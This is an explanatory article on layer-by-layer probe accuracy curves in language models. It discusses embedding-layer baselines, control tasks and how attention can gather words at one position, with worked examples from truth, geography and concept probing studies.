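# Layer-by-layer accuracy curves and embedding-layer baselines as controls in language model probing

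## What does a layer-by-layer probe curve measure?

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text from a language model's internal activations. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or concern content, such as whether a statement is true. The language model stays frozen while the probe trains. If the probe does well on texts outside its training set, the activations contain information that correlates with the property, in a form simple enough for the probe to use.

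Language models process text in layers, and researchers often train a separate probe on each layer. Plotting the probes' test accuracy against depth gives a layer-wise accuracy curve. Many such curves start low at the token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each piece of text before processing it further, and rise towards the middle of the network. Researchers often take this rise as evidence that the model computes the probed property and that the probe is doing more than recognising particular words. How far the rise supports that conclusion depends on the set-up, including what the vectors at each depth can contain.

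### From tokens to the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps that follow. Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in an embedding matrix, and the model represents a text of $n$ tokens by copying out the $n$ matching rows. These vectors form the embedding layer, or layer 0. A stack of transformer blocks then revises them. Each block contains an attention part, which computes for each position a weighted sum of information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. For the token at position $i$ and block $l$:

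$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The attention term stops at position $i$ because GPT-style models attend only to the current and earlier positions. BERT, an older model that appears often in the probing literature, attends in both directions.

Researchers call the running vector at a position its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Whatever a layer adds persists unless a later layer deletes it, so a vector from the middle of the network may still hold much information about which token is at its position. Any information it holds about other tokens must have arrived through attention, since the feed-forward part uses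 only the vector at its own position.

At layer 0 no attention has run, so, position aside, the word "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and the full stop after a true statement has the same vector as the full stop after a false one. In some models the initial vector combines a token embedding with a position embedding, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. A probe on the last token at layer 0 of such a model could in principle learn how long the text is. Models with rotary position embeddings instead add position information later, during attention, as *Curved Inference* (2025) explains.

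### One probe per layer

The layer-by-layer design goes back to work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took the activations $h$ at each layer of a trained network and fitted a linear classifier, $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, to predict the image's class. For a yes-or-no property this reduces to logistic regression:

$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

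Training chooses the probe's weights $w$ and bias $b$ to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that penalises the probe for giving low probability to the correct label. The model's own weights stay fixed. In effect, training searches for a single direction in activation space along which positive and negative examples separate. The problem is convex, so a poor score at some layer is not due to the optimiser getting stuck in a bad local minimum. The experimenter scores the probe on held-out examples, then trains a new one from scratch at the next layer.

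Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, an image classification network, the probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block they probed. They noted that this improvement seemed paradoxical, because by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, a layer cannot contain more information about the label than the layer that feeds it. Deeper layers can still score better because the curve tracks how accessible the information is to a linear classifier, not how much there is. In a language model, the inequality applies to the vectors at all positions taken together, but the vector at a single position can gain information with depth, since attention brings it in from elsewhere in the text.

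It therefore matters which positions the probe reads. Much of the early work on language predicted a label for each word from the vector at that word. For a property of a whole text, such as its truth or its sentiment, researchers need one vector per text, and they usually obtain it in one of two ways:

$$h^l_{\text{final}} = x_n^l \qquad\qquad h^l_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^l$$

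The left-hand formula is final-token reading, which gives the probe only the activation at the last token. The right-hand formula is mean-pooled reading, which averages the activations over all tokens; *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) used it for sentiment. Deep in the network, either vector can reflect the whole text. At layer 0, however, the mean-pooled vector averages the embeddings of all the tokens without regard to order, while the final-token vector is the embedding of one token. If every statement in a dataset ends with a full stop and the model adds no position vector, a final-token probe at layer 0 receives the same input for every example and cannot beat chance.

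### Which layer is the "first"?

Papers and software number layers differently. In the widely used Transformers library, entry 0 in the list of hidden states is the embedding output and entry 1 is the output of the first block, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) also numbers its blocks from 1. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) numbers them from 0, so "layer 0" in that notation can mean a block that already contains attention. "First layer" is also ambiguous, since some authors use it for the embedding output and others for the output of the first block.

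A score at chance on the embedding output shows only that the probe cannot predict the label from the token embeddings when they are read in that particular way. A score at chance after the first block is a stronger finding, because one round of attention could already have brought in information from other words. For the same reason, a high score after the first block does not show that isolated words are enough to predict the label.

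Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, trained probes to predict the part of speech of English words from each layer of a translation encoder. For the English-to-Arabic system, accuracy was 88.0% at layer 0, the embedding layer, and 92.4%, 91.9%, 92.0% and 92.1% at layers 1 to 4. The entire gain over the embeddings appears at layer 1. A reader who mistook layer 1 for the embedding layer would see a flat curve and might conclude that context adds nothing.

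### What to set beside a score

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score alone is not enough to tell.

The minimum standard is the chance level. Guessing on a balanced true-or-false dataset gives 50% accuracy, but if 80% of the statements are true, always answering "true" gives 80%. Some papers instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, because its chance level is 0.5 whatever the balance of classes. Chance can still be too lenient a standard. In the translation study, a table that gave each word its most frequent tag in the training data, without using a neural network, scored 91.95% on part of speech, a task with 34 possible tags. Probes on the upper layers reached about the same accuracy, 91–92%.

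Another check is to shuffle the labels and train the same probe again. If its test score doesn't drop to chance, the evaluation has a flaw, such as duplicates across the training and test sets. Ordinary shuffling does not expose a lexical shortcut, meaning a word that happens to correlate with the label, because it destroys that correlation too. A restricted shuffle is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether inserting them into another run, called patching, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so position still predicts the label. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls in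 all 50 cases at the layers covered in the main text, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Control tasks apply a similar idea to words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so it mainly helped the probe memorise, which is a good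 argument for linear probes.

In the same experiment, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer to 96.6% on its second, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the lower layer and that the probe uses it there. If so, a small difference in accuracy between two layers may reflect only how easily the probe can recognise words, not how well each layer encodes the property.

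*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, one fixed tag, so they reward pure memorisation and do not resemble language. Belinkov adds that it is less clear how to extend the method to properties of whole sentences, and truth is such a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes a control task as random labels for inputs but omits the rule that a word always gets the same label.

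### How the embedding layer became a baseline

Early probing work studied static word embeddings, which represent words without context. Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on these embeddings to see which linguistic properties they held. The embeddings became a point of comparison once models began to produce vectors that depend on the sentence. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, in which layer 0 represents each word in isolation and two recurrent layers above it take in the surrounding words. This design made it obvious to compare layer 0 with the layers above it.

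*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares probes on layer 0 with probes on higher layers. On part of speech, layer 0 reached about 90%, almost exactly what a table of each word's most frequent tag achieves (89.9%). Random, untrained embeddings did just as well when the probe had plenty of labelled data, because a probe can memorise a tag for any vector that stays the same each time the word occurs. The upper layers of the best language model reached 96.9%. The gap was far wider on supertagging, a finer task in which the label describes how a word combines with its neighbours, with 72.0% at layer 0 and 93.1% in the upper layers. Even in an untrained network, probes on higher layers outperformed probes on the embedding layer on both tasks, which suggests that learning does not account for the whole rise.

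Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, then applied the comparison systematically to four models and a suite of linguistic tasks. They trained the same probe on the context-free word vectors and called the result a lexical baseline, a measure of what the probe can predict without the surrounding words. The probe was a small neural network. For the scores below, it received a learned mixture of all layers, including layer 0, so the scores do not give a layer-by-layer curve, but they show how much the baseline varies by task. They are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

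| Task | ELMo, layer 0 | ELMo, all layers | BERT-large, layer 0 | BERT-large, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Type of named entity | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Relation between two entities | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |
| Pronoun reference (Winograd) | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |

ELMo scores 96 for named entities and 78 for relations, but context contributes under 4 points to the first score and 22 to the second. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues later described baseline comparison as subtracting the probe's performance on the baseline from its performance on the representation. They then proposed an alternative, conditional probing, which gives the probe both at once. Not everyone who trains probes has adopted such controls. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe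 (2024) observe that recent work with linear probes on language models is open to many of the same criticisms as the older literature.

The relation task also shows why the difference in accuracy between layer 0 and a middle layer is hard to interpret. Tenney and colleagues suspected that many of the task's examples could be solved from a key word elsewhere in the sentence, such as "caused" for cause and effect. When they gave the layer-0 probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, it recovered more than 70% of ELMo's 22-point gain over the embeddings, with no model to interpret the words. A final-token probe for truth starts with even less information at layer 0, often just the embedding of a punctuation mark, so its accuracy has more room to rise as later layers add information about which other words are present.

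## How do papers argue from a low score at the embedding layer?

Tenney and colleagues reported a score for the embedding layer beside each score for the whole model, so readers could see what context added. Researchers who probe for truth, geography or a model's own future behaviour have treated the early layers less consistently. Some report a score at layer 0 and draw a conclusion from it. Others say only that accuracy is low in the early layers, or start their accuracy curves halfway through the network.

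### Truth and geography probes from 2023

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Their dataset contains 6,084 sentences on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They ran the sentences through two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, and read the activation at the final word. The probe was a small neural network, and they always tested it on a topic it had not been trained on.

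Azaria and Mitchell concluded that language models "possess an internal representation of statement accuracy" from results that include no embedding-layer baseline. The shallowest layer they probed was the 16th. They skipped the earlier ones on the untested assumption that layers close to the input are "likely focused on extracting lower-level information". With OPT, average accuracy rose from 65.2% at layer 16 to 71.0% at layer 20, then fell to 64.5% at the last layer. With Llama 2, it was 83.0% at layer 16 and fell at each deeper layer they tried, to 71.1% at the last, so the real peak may lie before layer 16. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on sentence embeddings from BERT, which gave 54.3%. But BERT is a different model and also takes context into account, so its low score doesn't show how accurate a probe would be on the word embeddings of OPT or Llama 2.

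A probe at layer 0 might have scored slightly above chance on this dataset. Azaria and Mitchell made false statements by replacing the correct value with one from another row of their source table, redrawing whenever the two matched. The redraw makes common values rarer in false statements than in true ones. If 40% of the companies had their headquarters in the United States and the rest were spread thinly over many countries, "United States" would end 40% of the true headquarters statements but only about 24% of the false ones. Testing on an unseen topic limits how far a probe can exploit this pattern, and an embedding-layer score would have shown how much it could still do so.

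Later work reused both the probe and the choice of layers. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 and two more counted from the end, then reports the best one for each model and probe. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a sweep over layers that picks the one with the highest AUROC on a development set (data reserved for tuning). Sweeps like these are used to choose a good layer, and the low-scoring layers play no part in the argument.

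In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simpler statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and Llama 2 models of three sizes. They read the activation at the closing full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they read the activation at the final word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false. Using the full stop removes this problem because it is the same token in every statement.

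Marks and Tegmark claim that a clear separation between true and false statements "emerges rapidly in early-middle layers", and later for complex statements such as conjunctions. Their evidence for this is visual and comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, without using the labels. The main text gives no probe accuracy by layer, and so no score at layer 0. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction, and their negated versions separate along the opposite one. The two directions then become perpendicular, and they line up only in later layers. An accuracy curve could hide this change, because a probe trained and tested only on the plain statements could score well throughout. Marks and Tegmark conclude that large enough models "linearly represent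 the truth or falsehood of factual statements" because probes transferred between datasets and because editing activations changed which statements the model treated as true, not because of the pattern across layers.

The transformer design does not require a linear separation between true and false statements to appear late. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced it in a toy transformer with a single layer, using data in which true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements. A low score in the early layers is therefore specific to the model and dataset tested.

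Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 and Pythia models the names of places, people, artworks and news events. They trained linear probes at every layer to predict latitude and longitude or a date from the activation at the last token of each name. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They found that the representations "smoothly increase in quality throughout the first half of the layers" before levelling off. At 60% of the depth of Llama 2 70B, R² was 0.911 for places around the world, 0.835 for the death years of historical figures and 0.359 for places in New York City.

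Gurnee and Tegmark give no score for the earliest layer and do not say whether their curve starts at the embedding output. They use the curve to locate the representations, not to show that the probe does more than read words. They did limit one form of word-reading when they prepared the data. About a quarter of the world place names ended in a state or province, so they changed names like "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County". The probe can no longer read "Iowa" directly off the last token, but attention can still pass information about that word to it.

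### Layer curves from 2026

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied how background text changes the way a model represents truth. They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and read the final token of the prompt. Each statement appears in two prompts, one directing the model to support it and one directing the model to refute it. Every statement therefore yields one true and one false completion, so its words alone cannot predict the label. They mainly measured the angle between two directions that separate true from false, one with the background text and one without. The two directions are almost perpendicular in the early layers. In the two larger models, they move closer together from about layer 9.

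Adarsh and colleagues explain the early phase by suggesting that a direction for truth "can potentially have less meaning in early layers". To check this, they trained probes at each layer. Accuracy was "usually low in the earlier layers" and peaked in the middle. They plot the curves but quote no values by layer and do not single out the embedding layer. The low scores support the claim that truth is not yet readable in the early layers.

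Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, argue directly from layer 0, which they state is the embedding output. They trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remain in the answer a model is writing. They compared layers using Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and read every token of each answer. The average error is high in the early layers, falls through the middle of the network and levels off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. They plot the error at layer 0 but don't give its value in the text, where they describe it as far from the error of a probe that reads all layers at once. From this they conclude that the signal is "not a property of the current token in isolation".

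A probe that reads all layers at once receives far more input than a probe on one layer, so the comparison between them is uneven. The layer-by-layer curve gives a fairer comparison, because each of its probes reads a single vector, and it supports the same conclusion.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave 100 everyday requests, each containing a mild conflict of values, to Llama 3.3 70B. The model asked for clarification on 42 and gave a substantive answer to the other 58. Jalal-Kamali used a logistic regression probe at the last token of the prompt to predict which kind of response would follow. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 0.5 despite the uneven split.

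The score was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, peaking at 0.866. Jalal-Kamali also reran the whole procedure 200 times at each layer with shuffled labels. Every layer from 4 onward scored higher than the shuffled runs, which implies that layer 0 did not. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 when trained on a 1-billion-parameter model that had written none of the responses. Jalal-Kamali treats this control as a measure of what the prompt alone reveals, since some requests are more ambiguous than others. The paper concludes that ambiguity "alone does not explain that margin" of 14 points, though the larger model may also represent the same prompt in more detail.

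### The argument step by step

None of these papers states the full argument that a low score at layer 0 means the model computes the property, but it would go roughly as follows.

1. At layer 0, each vector depends on its own token and on no other.
2. If the words gave the property away, a probe at layer 0 would score well.
3. The probe at layer 0 scores close to chance.
4. So the words do not give the property away.
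5. The same kind of probe scores well at a middle layer, on texts outside its training set.
6. So the middle-layer probe uses something that the blocks in between have produced.
7. So the model computes the property, and the probe reads the result instead of the words.

Step 1 is true by definition if "layer 0" means the embedding output. Steps 3 and 5 are measurements. Some papers have only a weaker version of step 3, in which layer 0 scores well below the middle layers but possibly above chance. In that case the words may explain part of the result.

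Step 2 is the weakest premise, because a final-token probe at layer 0 uses only that token's embedding. Suppose every false statement in a dataset contains the word "allegedly", no true statement does, and all of them end in a full stop. A probe on the full stop will score at chance at layer 0, even though the presence of one word determines every label. Step 2 holds for this probe only if "the words" means the one token it uses.

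The inference from step 6 to step 7 has two gaps. Attention might only copy information about "allegedly" to the full stop, and accuracy would then rise with depth even though the model had not computed the property. The blocks might also compute something that only correlates with the property, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark raise for their own results. A model might represent only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn each country's latitude from its training labels and place every city at the centre of its country.

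"Language Models Represent Space and Time" tests its probes on whole countries held out from training. The error for a place is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is, so random guessing gives 0.5. Holding out countries raised the error for Llama 2 70B from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right position relative to the others but not in the right absolute location. The paper calls this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography, and notes that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that ignores national borders could produce the same pattern.

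### What a low score can rule out

The phrase "not merely reading words" covers at least three claims, each stronger than the one before.

- **The token claim:** the token at the probed position does not give the property away.
- **The word claim:** no individual word anywhere in the text gives it away.
- **The wording claim:** no surface feature of the text gives it away, including phrases, word order, length and format.

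The wording claim is that, in a given dataset, a classifier cannot predict the label from shallow features without the knowledge or reasoning the property calls for. It cannot mean that the text lacks the information, since the model computes its activations from the text alone.

One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, with statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", shows how some of these claims can hold without others. A probe on the full stop cannot beat chance at layer 0, so the token claim holds. The dataset has 1,980 statements, exactly the number of ordered pairs that 45 numbers give, so it may contain every pair in both orders. If it does, the word claim holds too, because swapping the two numbers reverses the label but leaves the set of words unchanged, so a mean-pooled probe at layer 0 cannot beat chance either.

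The wording claim fails because the numbers in a statement can predict its label. Answering "false" when the second number is in the upper half of the range, and "true" otherwise, is right about 76% of the time. A classifier can get every statement right if it has one weight for each number when it comes first and another for when it comes second. It needs no prior knowledge of arithmetic, because it can learn the order of the numbers from the labels. A middle-layer probe could succeed in the same way once attention had carried information about which number came first and which came second to the full stop.

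The table sets the claim that each paper's conclusion needs beside what its layer scores support.

| Paper | Score at the earliest layer reported | Claim that the conclusion needs | What the layer scores support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | 65.2% (OPT) and 83.0% (Llama 2), both at layer 16 | Wording claim | None of the three |
| Marks and Tegmark | None in the main text | Wording claim | None, though reading the full stop secures the token claim |
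| Gurnee and Tegmark | Plotted, no value quoted | Wording claim | None clearly, though reordering the names helps with the token claim |
| Adarsh and colleagues | "Usually low", no value quoted | None of the three | Truth is hard to read at the final token in early layers |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Plotted at layer 0, no value quoted | Token claim | Token claim |
| Jalal-Kamali | 0.63 at layer 0 | Wording claim, for the view that the probe reads more than the prompt's ambiguity | Token claim at most |

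For the 2023 papers, the table covers only the evidence from layers. Marks and Tegmark, for example, support the wording claim mainly with transfer tests, which the table leaves out.

Merzouk and colleagues match their conclusion to their baseline most closely. Their wording, "not a property of the current token in isolation", is almost identical to the token claim. Their broader thesis, that models carry an internal estimate of how much they have left to write, needs more evidence than layer 0 can provide, because in a model with rotary position embeddings, such as Qwen3, the layer 0 vector contains no information about how far into the answer a token is. Some of the improvement with depth could therefore come from the model tracking position.

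Other experiments in the paper address this, though on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. One baseline predicts the total length once, at the end of the prompt, and then counts down by one at each token. On GSM8K its average error was 44.0 tokens, compared with 36.6 for the probe that reads every position and 70.2 for always guessing the median. Position and an initial estimate thus account for most, but not all, of the probe's improvement over the median. For predicting total length from the prompt, a regression on surface features (the prompt's length and vocabulary) achieved half of the probe's improvement over the median.

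An average error at layer 0 is also weak evidence about particular words. Merzouk and colleagues found that the predicted remaining length jumps by about 73 tokens when the model writes "Wait", a sign that it is about to revise its answer. At comparable positions without the word, the prediction barely changes. They acknowledge that the probe may just have learned to associate "Wait" with long remainders. A layer-0 probe could test this because it gives the same prediction for every "Wait", whatever came before. If its prediction jumped by a similar amount, the word alone would explain the effect.

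Jalal-Kamali's score of 0.63 may not come from the embedding layer. The paper describes its layers as decoder layers, so layer 0 may be the output of the first block. Chat-formatted prompts normally end with the same marker. If these prompts did, a probe on the embeddings would score exactly 0.5, so a score of 0.63 would have to come from a vector that attention had already changed.

The small model is the more informative control because its activations reflect the whole prompt, not just one token. Its score of 0.72 is about 60% of the way from chance to the large model's peak, so much of the information the probe uses in the 70-billion-parameter model is also present in a much weaker model. The remaining gap could reflect a decision specific to the large model, or a more accurate representation of which requests are ambiguous.

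Jalal-Kamali also intervened on the model by adding the direction that separates the two groups of activations, which raised the share of clarifying responses on 50 test requests from 40% to 86%. Removing the direction cut the number of clarifying responses from 21 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction changed the counts little. These results are good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but they do not establish the wording claim, because a direction that encodes how ambiguous a request is could produce the same results.

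## Can accuracy rise merely because attention gathers words at one position?

Accuracy can rise merely because attention gathers words at one position, and a single attention head is enough to cause this. Two processes can make a probe on the last token more accurate with depth, and their accuracy curves can look the same. In aggregation, attention carries information about earlier words to the last position without deriving anything new from it. In computation, the model works out something that no individual word provides, such as whether a city is in the country mentioned later in the sentence.

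The low starting point does not help to tell them apart. If every text ends in a full stop and the model adds no position vector, the probe's input at layer 0 is always the full stop's embedding, $e_\bullet$, and its output is always

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot e_\bullet + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The best that training can do is set $p$ to the share of positive examples, whether one conspicuous word settles every label or every label depends on a hard calculation.

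### One attention head, written out

Attention changes this in the first block. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, write the output of an attention head as a weighted sum of transformed token vectors. For a head in the first block, reading at the last position $n$:

$$o_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j V e_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q \cdot k_l)}$$

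Here $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$, and $V$ is a matrix learned in training. The query $q$ comes from the last token and the key $k_j$ from token $j$. Their dot product determines how much the last position takes from token $j$, and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1. The model multiplies the head's output by another learned matrix and adds the result to the vector already at that position. With $M$ for the product of the two matrices, the vector at the full stop becomes

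$$x = e_\bullet + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j M e_j$$

Suppose the head spreads its attention evenly, so that every $\alpha_j$ is $1/n$. A linear probe on $x$ then computes

$$w \cdot x + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(t_j) + c, \qquad s(t) = w \cdot M e_t, \qquad c = w \cdot e_\bullet + b$$

where $t_j$ is the $j$-th token. Each word in the vocabulary has a fixed score $s(t)$, and the probe averages the scores and compares the result with a threshold. This is a bag-of-words classifier. Shuffling the words would not change its output, and no word's score depends on which other words are present.

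Even weights make the algebra simple, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Every text ends in the same token, so the query $q$ is the same in every text, and $\exp(q \cdot k_j)$ depends only on the word at position $j$. Call it $a(t_j)$. The probe answers "positive" whenever

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} a(t_j)\,\big[s(t_j) + c\big] > 0$$

which is still a sum of one fixed number per word. The result holds for a single head that ignores position. With several heads the sum is no longer exactly additive, although word order still plays no part. Order can enter once the attention weights depend on position, as they do with rotary embeddings, and the feed-forward part of the block can combine words.

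Some real attention heads weight words almost evenly. Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found heads, mostly in the lower layers, that put at most 10% of their attention on any one word. They call the output of such a head "roughly a bag-of-vectors representation of the sentence". Other heads are far more selective, and four of them put more than half of their attention on the previous token. *LayerCake* (2025) measured attention from the first token of a model's answer and found that punctuation received the largest share in layers 0 to 4. Uneven attention slows the gathering of content words but doesn't necessarily prevent it, because a linear probe can give a large weight to a weak signal.

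### A worked example

In a toy example, six tokens have two-dimensional embeddings: "ice" (3, 0), "wood" (−3, 0), "melts" (2, 0), "burns" (−4, 0), "allegedly" (0, 4) and the full stop (1, 0). They make up four texts, two labelled true and two false. Each noun and each verb occurs once under each label, so only "allegedly" predicts the label. The head attends equally to every token in a text and $M$ leaves vectors unchanged, so attention adds the average of the text's embeddings to the full stop's vector.

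| Text | Label | Full stop at layer 0 | Average of all embeddings | Full stop after attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice melts. | True | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Wood burns. | True | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Ice allegedly burns. | False | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Wood allegedly melts. | False | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

At layer 0 the probe gets 50%. After attention it gets 100%, because it can answer "false" whenever the second coordinate exceeds 0.5. The probe has still learned nothing about ice or wood, and it would label "Wood melts." true. A probe trained on the averaged embeddings in the fourth column also gets 100%, which shows that averaging the embeddings is enough to produce the rise.

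In the example, averaging also makes the probe miss a single "allegedly" in a text of eight or more tokens. The word adds $4/n$ to the second coordinate of a text with $n$ tokens, which is 0.5 or less when $n \geq 8$.

### Final-token and averaged readings compared

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared the two readings on real models. They wanted low-compute probes for monitoring which abstract concepts a model's activations reflect, and chose ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They built their examples in pairs to keep probes from using sentence structure to predict the label. For each pair, GPT-4o imitated the structure of one to three consecutive sentences from a Project Gutenberg book, writing one text with the concept and one without. In one ambition pair, Jake announces "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and Sarah posts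 "I need the followers to see this".

GPT-4o then relabelled every text. On hand-labelled samples, it was right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels. They also removed pairs that named the concept or used a close synonym. For ambition, they removed pairs with any word containing "ambit" or "aspir". The ambition dataset has 11,854 texts.

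They trained linear probes on every layer of seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the final-token accuracy for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

| Concept | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | About 50% | 81% | 91% | 92% |
| Investigation | About 50% | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| Democracy | About 50% | 79% | 96% | 95% |
| Envy | About 50% | 84% | 95% | 94% |

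Abdelwahab and colleagues had expected the low scores at layer 0. The scores are close to 50% but not exactly 50%, probably because the texts do not all end in the same punctuation mark.

For ambition, a probe on the average of the layer 0 embeddings reached 87% accuracy. Final-token accuracy rises by 42 points between layer 0 and layer 32, and averaging the embeddings recovers 37 of those points without running any blocks. The averaged embeddings also beat the final token after the first block, which suggests that one round of attention had not yet gathered all the useful information in the words. Probe size also affects the early part of the curve. When Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the layer 1 activations from 4,096 dimensions to 80, accuracy for democracy rose from 79% to 88%, so some of the improvement in later layers reflects how hard the probe is to train.

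Word presence predicts the label so well because of how Abdelwahab and colleagues made the pairs. The templates control sentence structure but not vocabulary. The prompt for the texts without the concept asked for content irrelevant to it, so the two texts in a pair often differ in most of their content words. Removing "ambition" and "aspire" still leaves "aim", "excel" and "milestone" in the published examples. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that subtle patterns may still reveal the label. They also trained probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%, but that check cannot detect whether a probe relies on words such as "aim".

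They agree that their short texts can be classified "much like in a bag-of-words model", but argue that this approach fails in longer contexts, which require the model's own computation. To test this, they had a language model write 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept. Each story has three paragraphs of ten sentences without the concept, joined by two linking sentences that contain it. They ran the ambition probes on layer 13 of Llama 3 8B after every word. The final-token probe's average output rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it elsewhere. A probe on the running average of all activations so far did not show this pattern, because the many unrelated words diluted the few relevant ones.

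This result is better evidence about averaging than about words. The running average uses layer 13 activations, which already contain context, so the test does not compare the model with its embeddings. The average also covers the whole story up to that point. If the sentences are about equally long, the first linking sentence makes up one eleventh of the average, while the probe was trained on texts of one to three sentences. An average over the current sentence alone might well have tracked the concept. An attention head that gives more weight to recent words would also produce a rise and fall at the last token, even if it only carried those words forward. The stories do show that the final-token vector is more useful than a running average for monitoring a long text, but they do not show that the model has computed anything beyond the presence of recent words.

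### When the probe on every token improves at once

Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, report an even steeper rise. They studied four sentence patterns:

- resultative: "She painted the wall red"
- caused-motion: "He pushed the cart into the garage"
- ditransitive: "She gave him a book"
- way: "He fought his way to the top"

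The dataset had 200 sentences of each kind from published fiction, and each probe was a linear classifier trained to identify the pattern from the vector of a single token. With four equally common classes, chance is 25%. Every probe scored close to chance at layer 1. From layer 2 through layer 12, every probe scored above 90%, whether it read the subject, the verb, the object, the determiner or the marker that BERT places at the start of each text.

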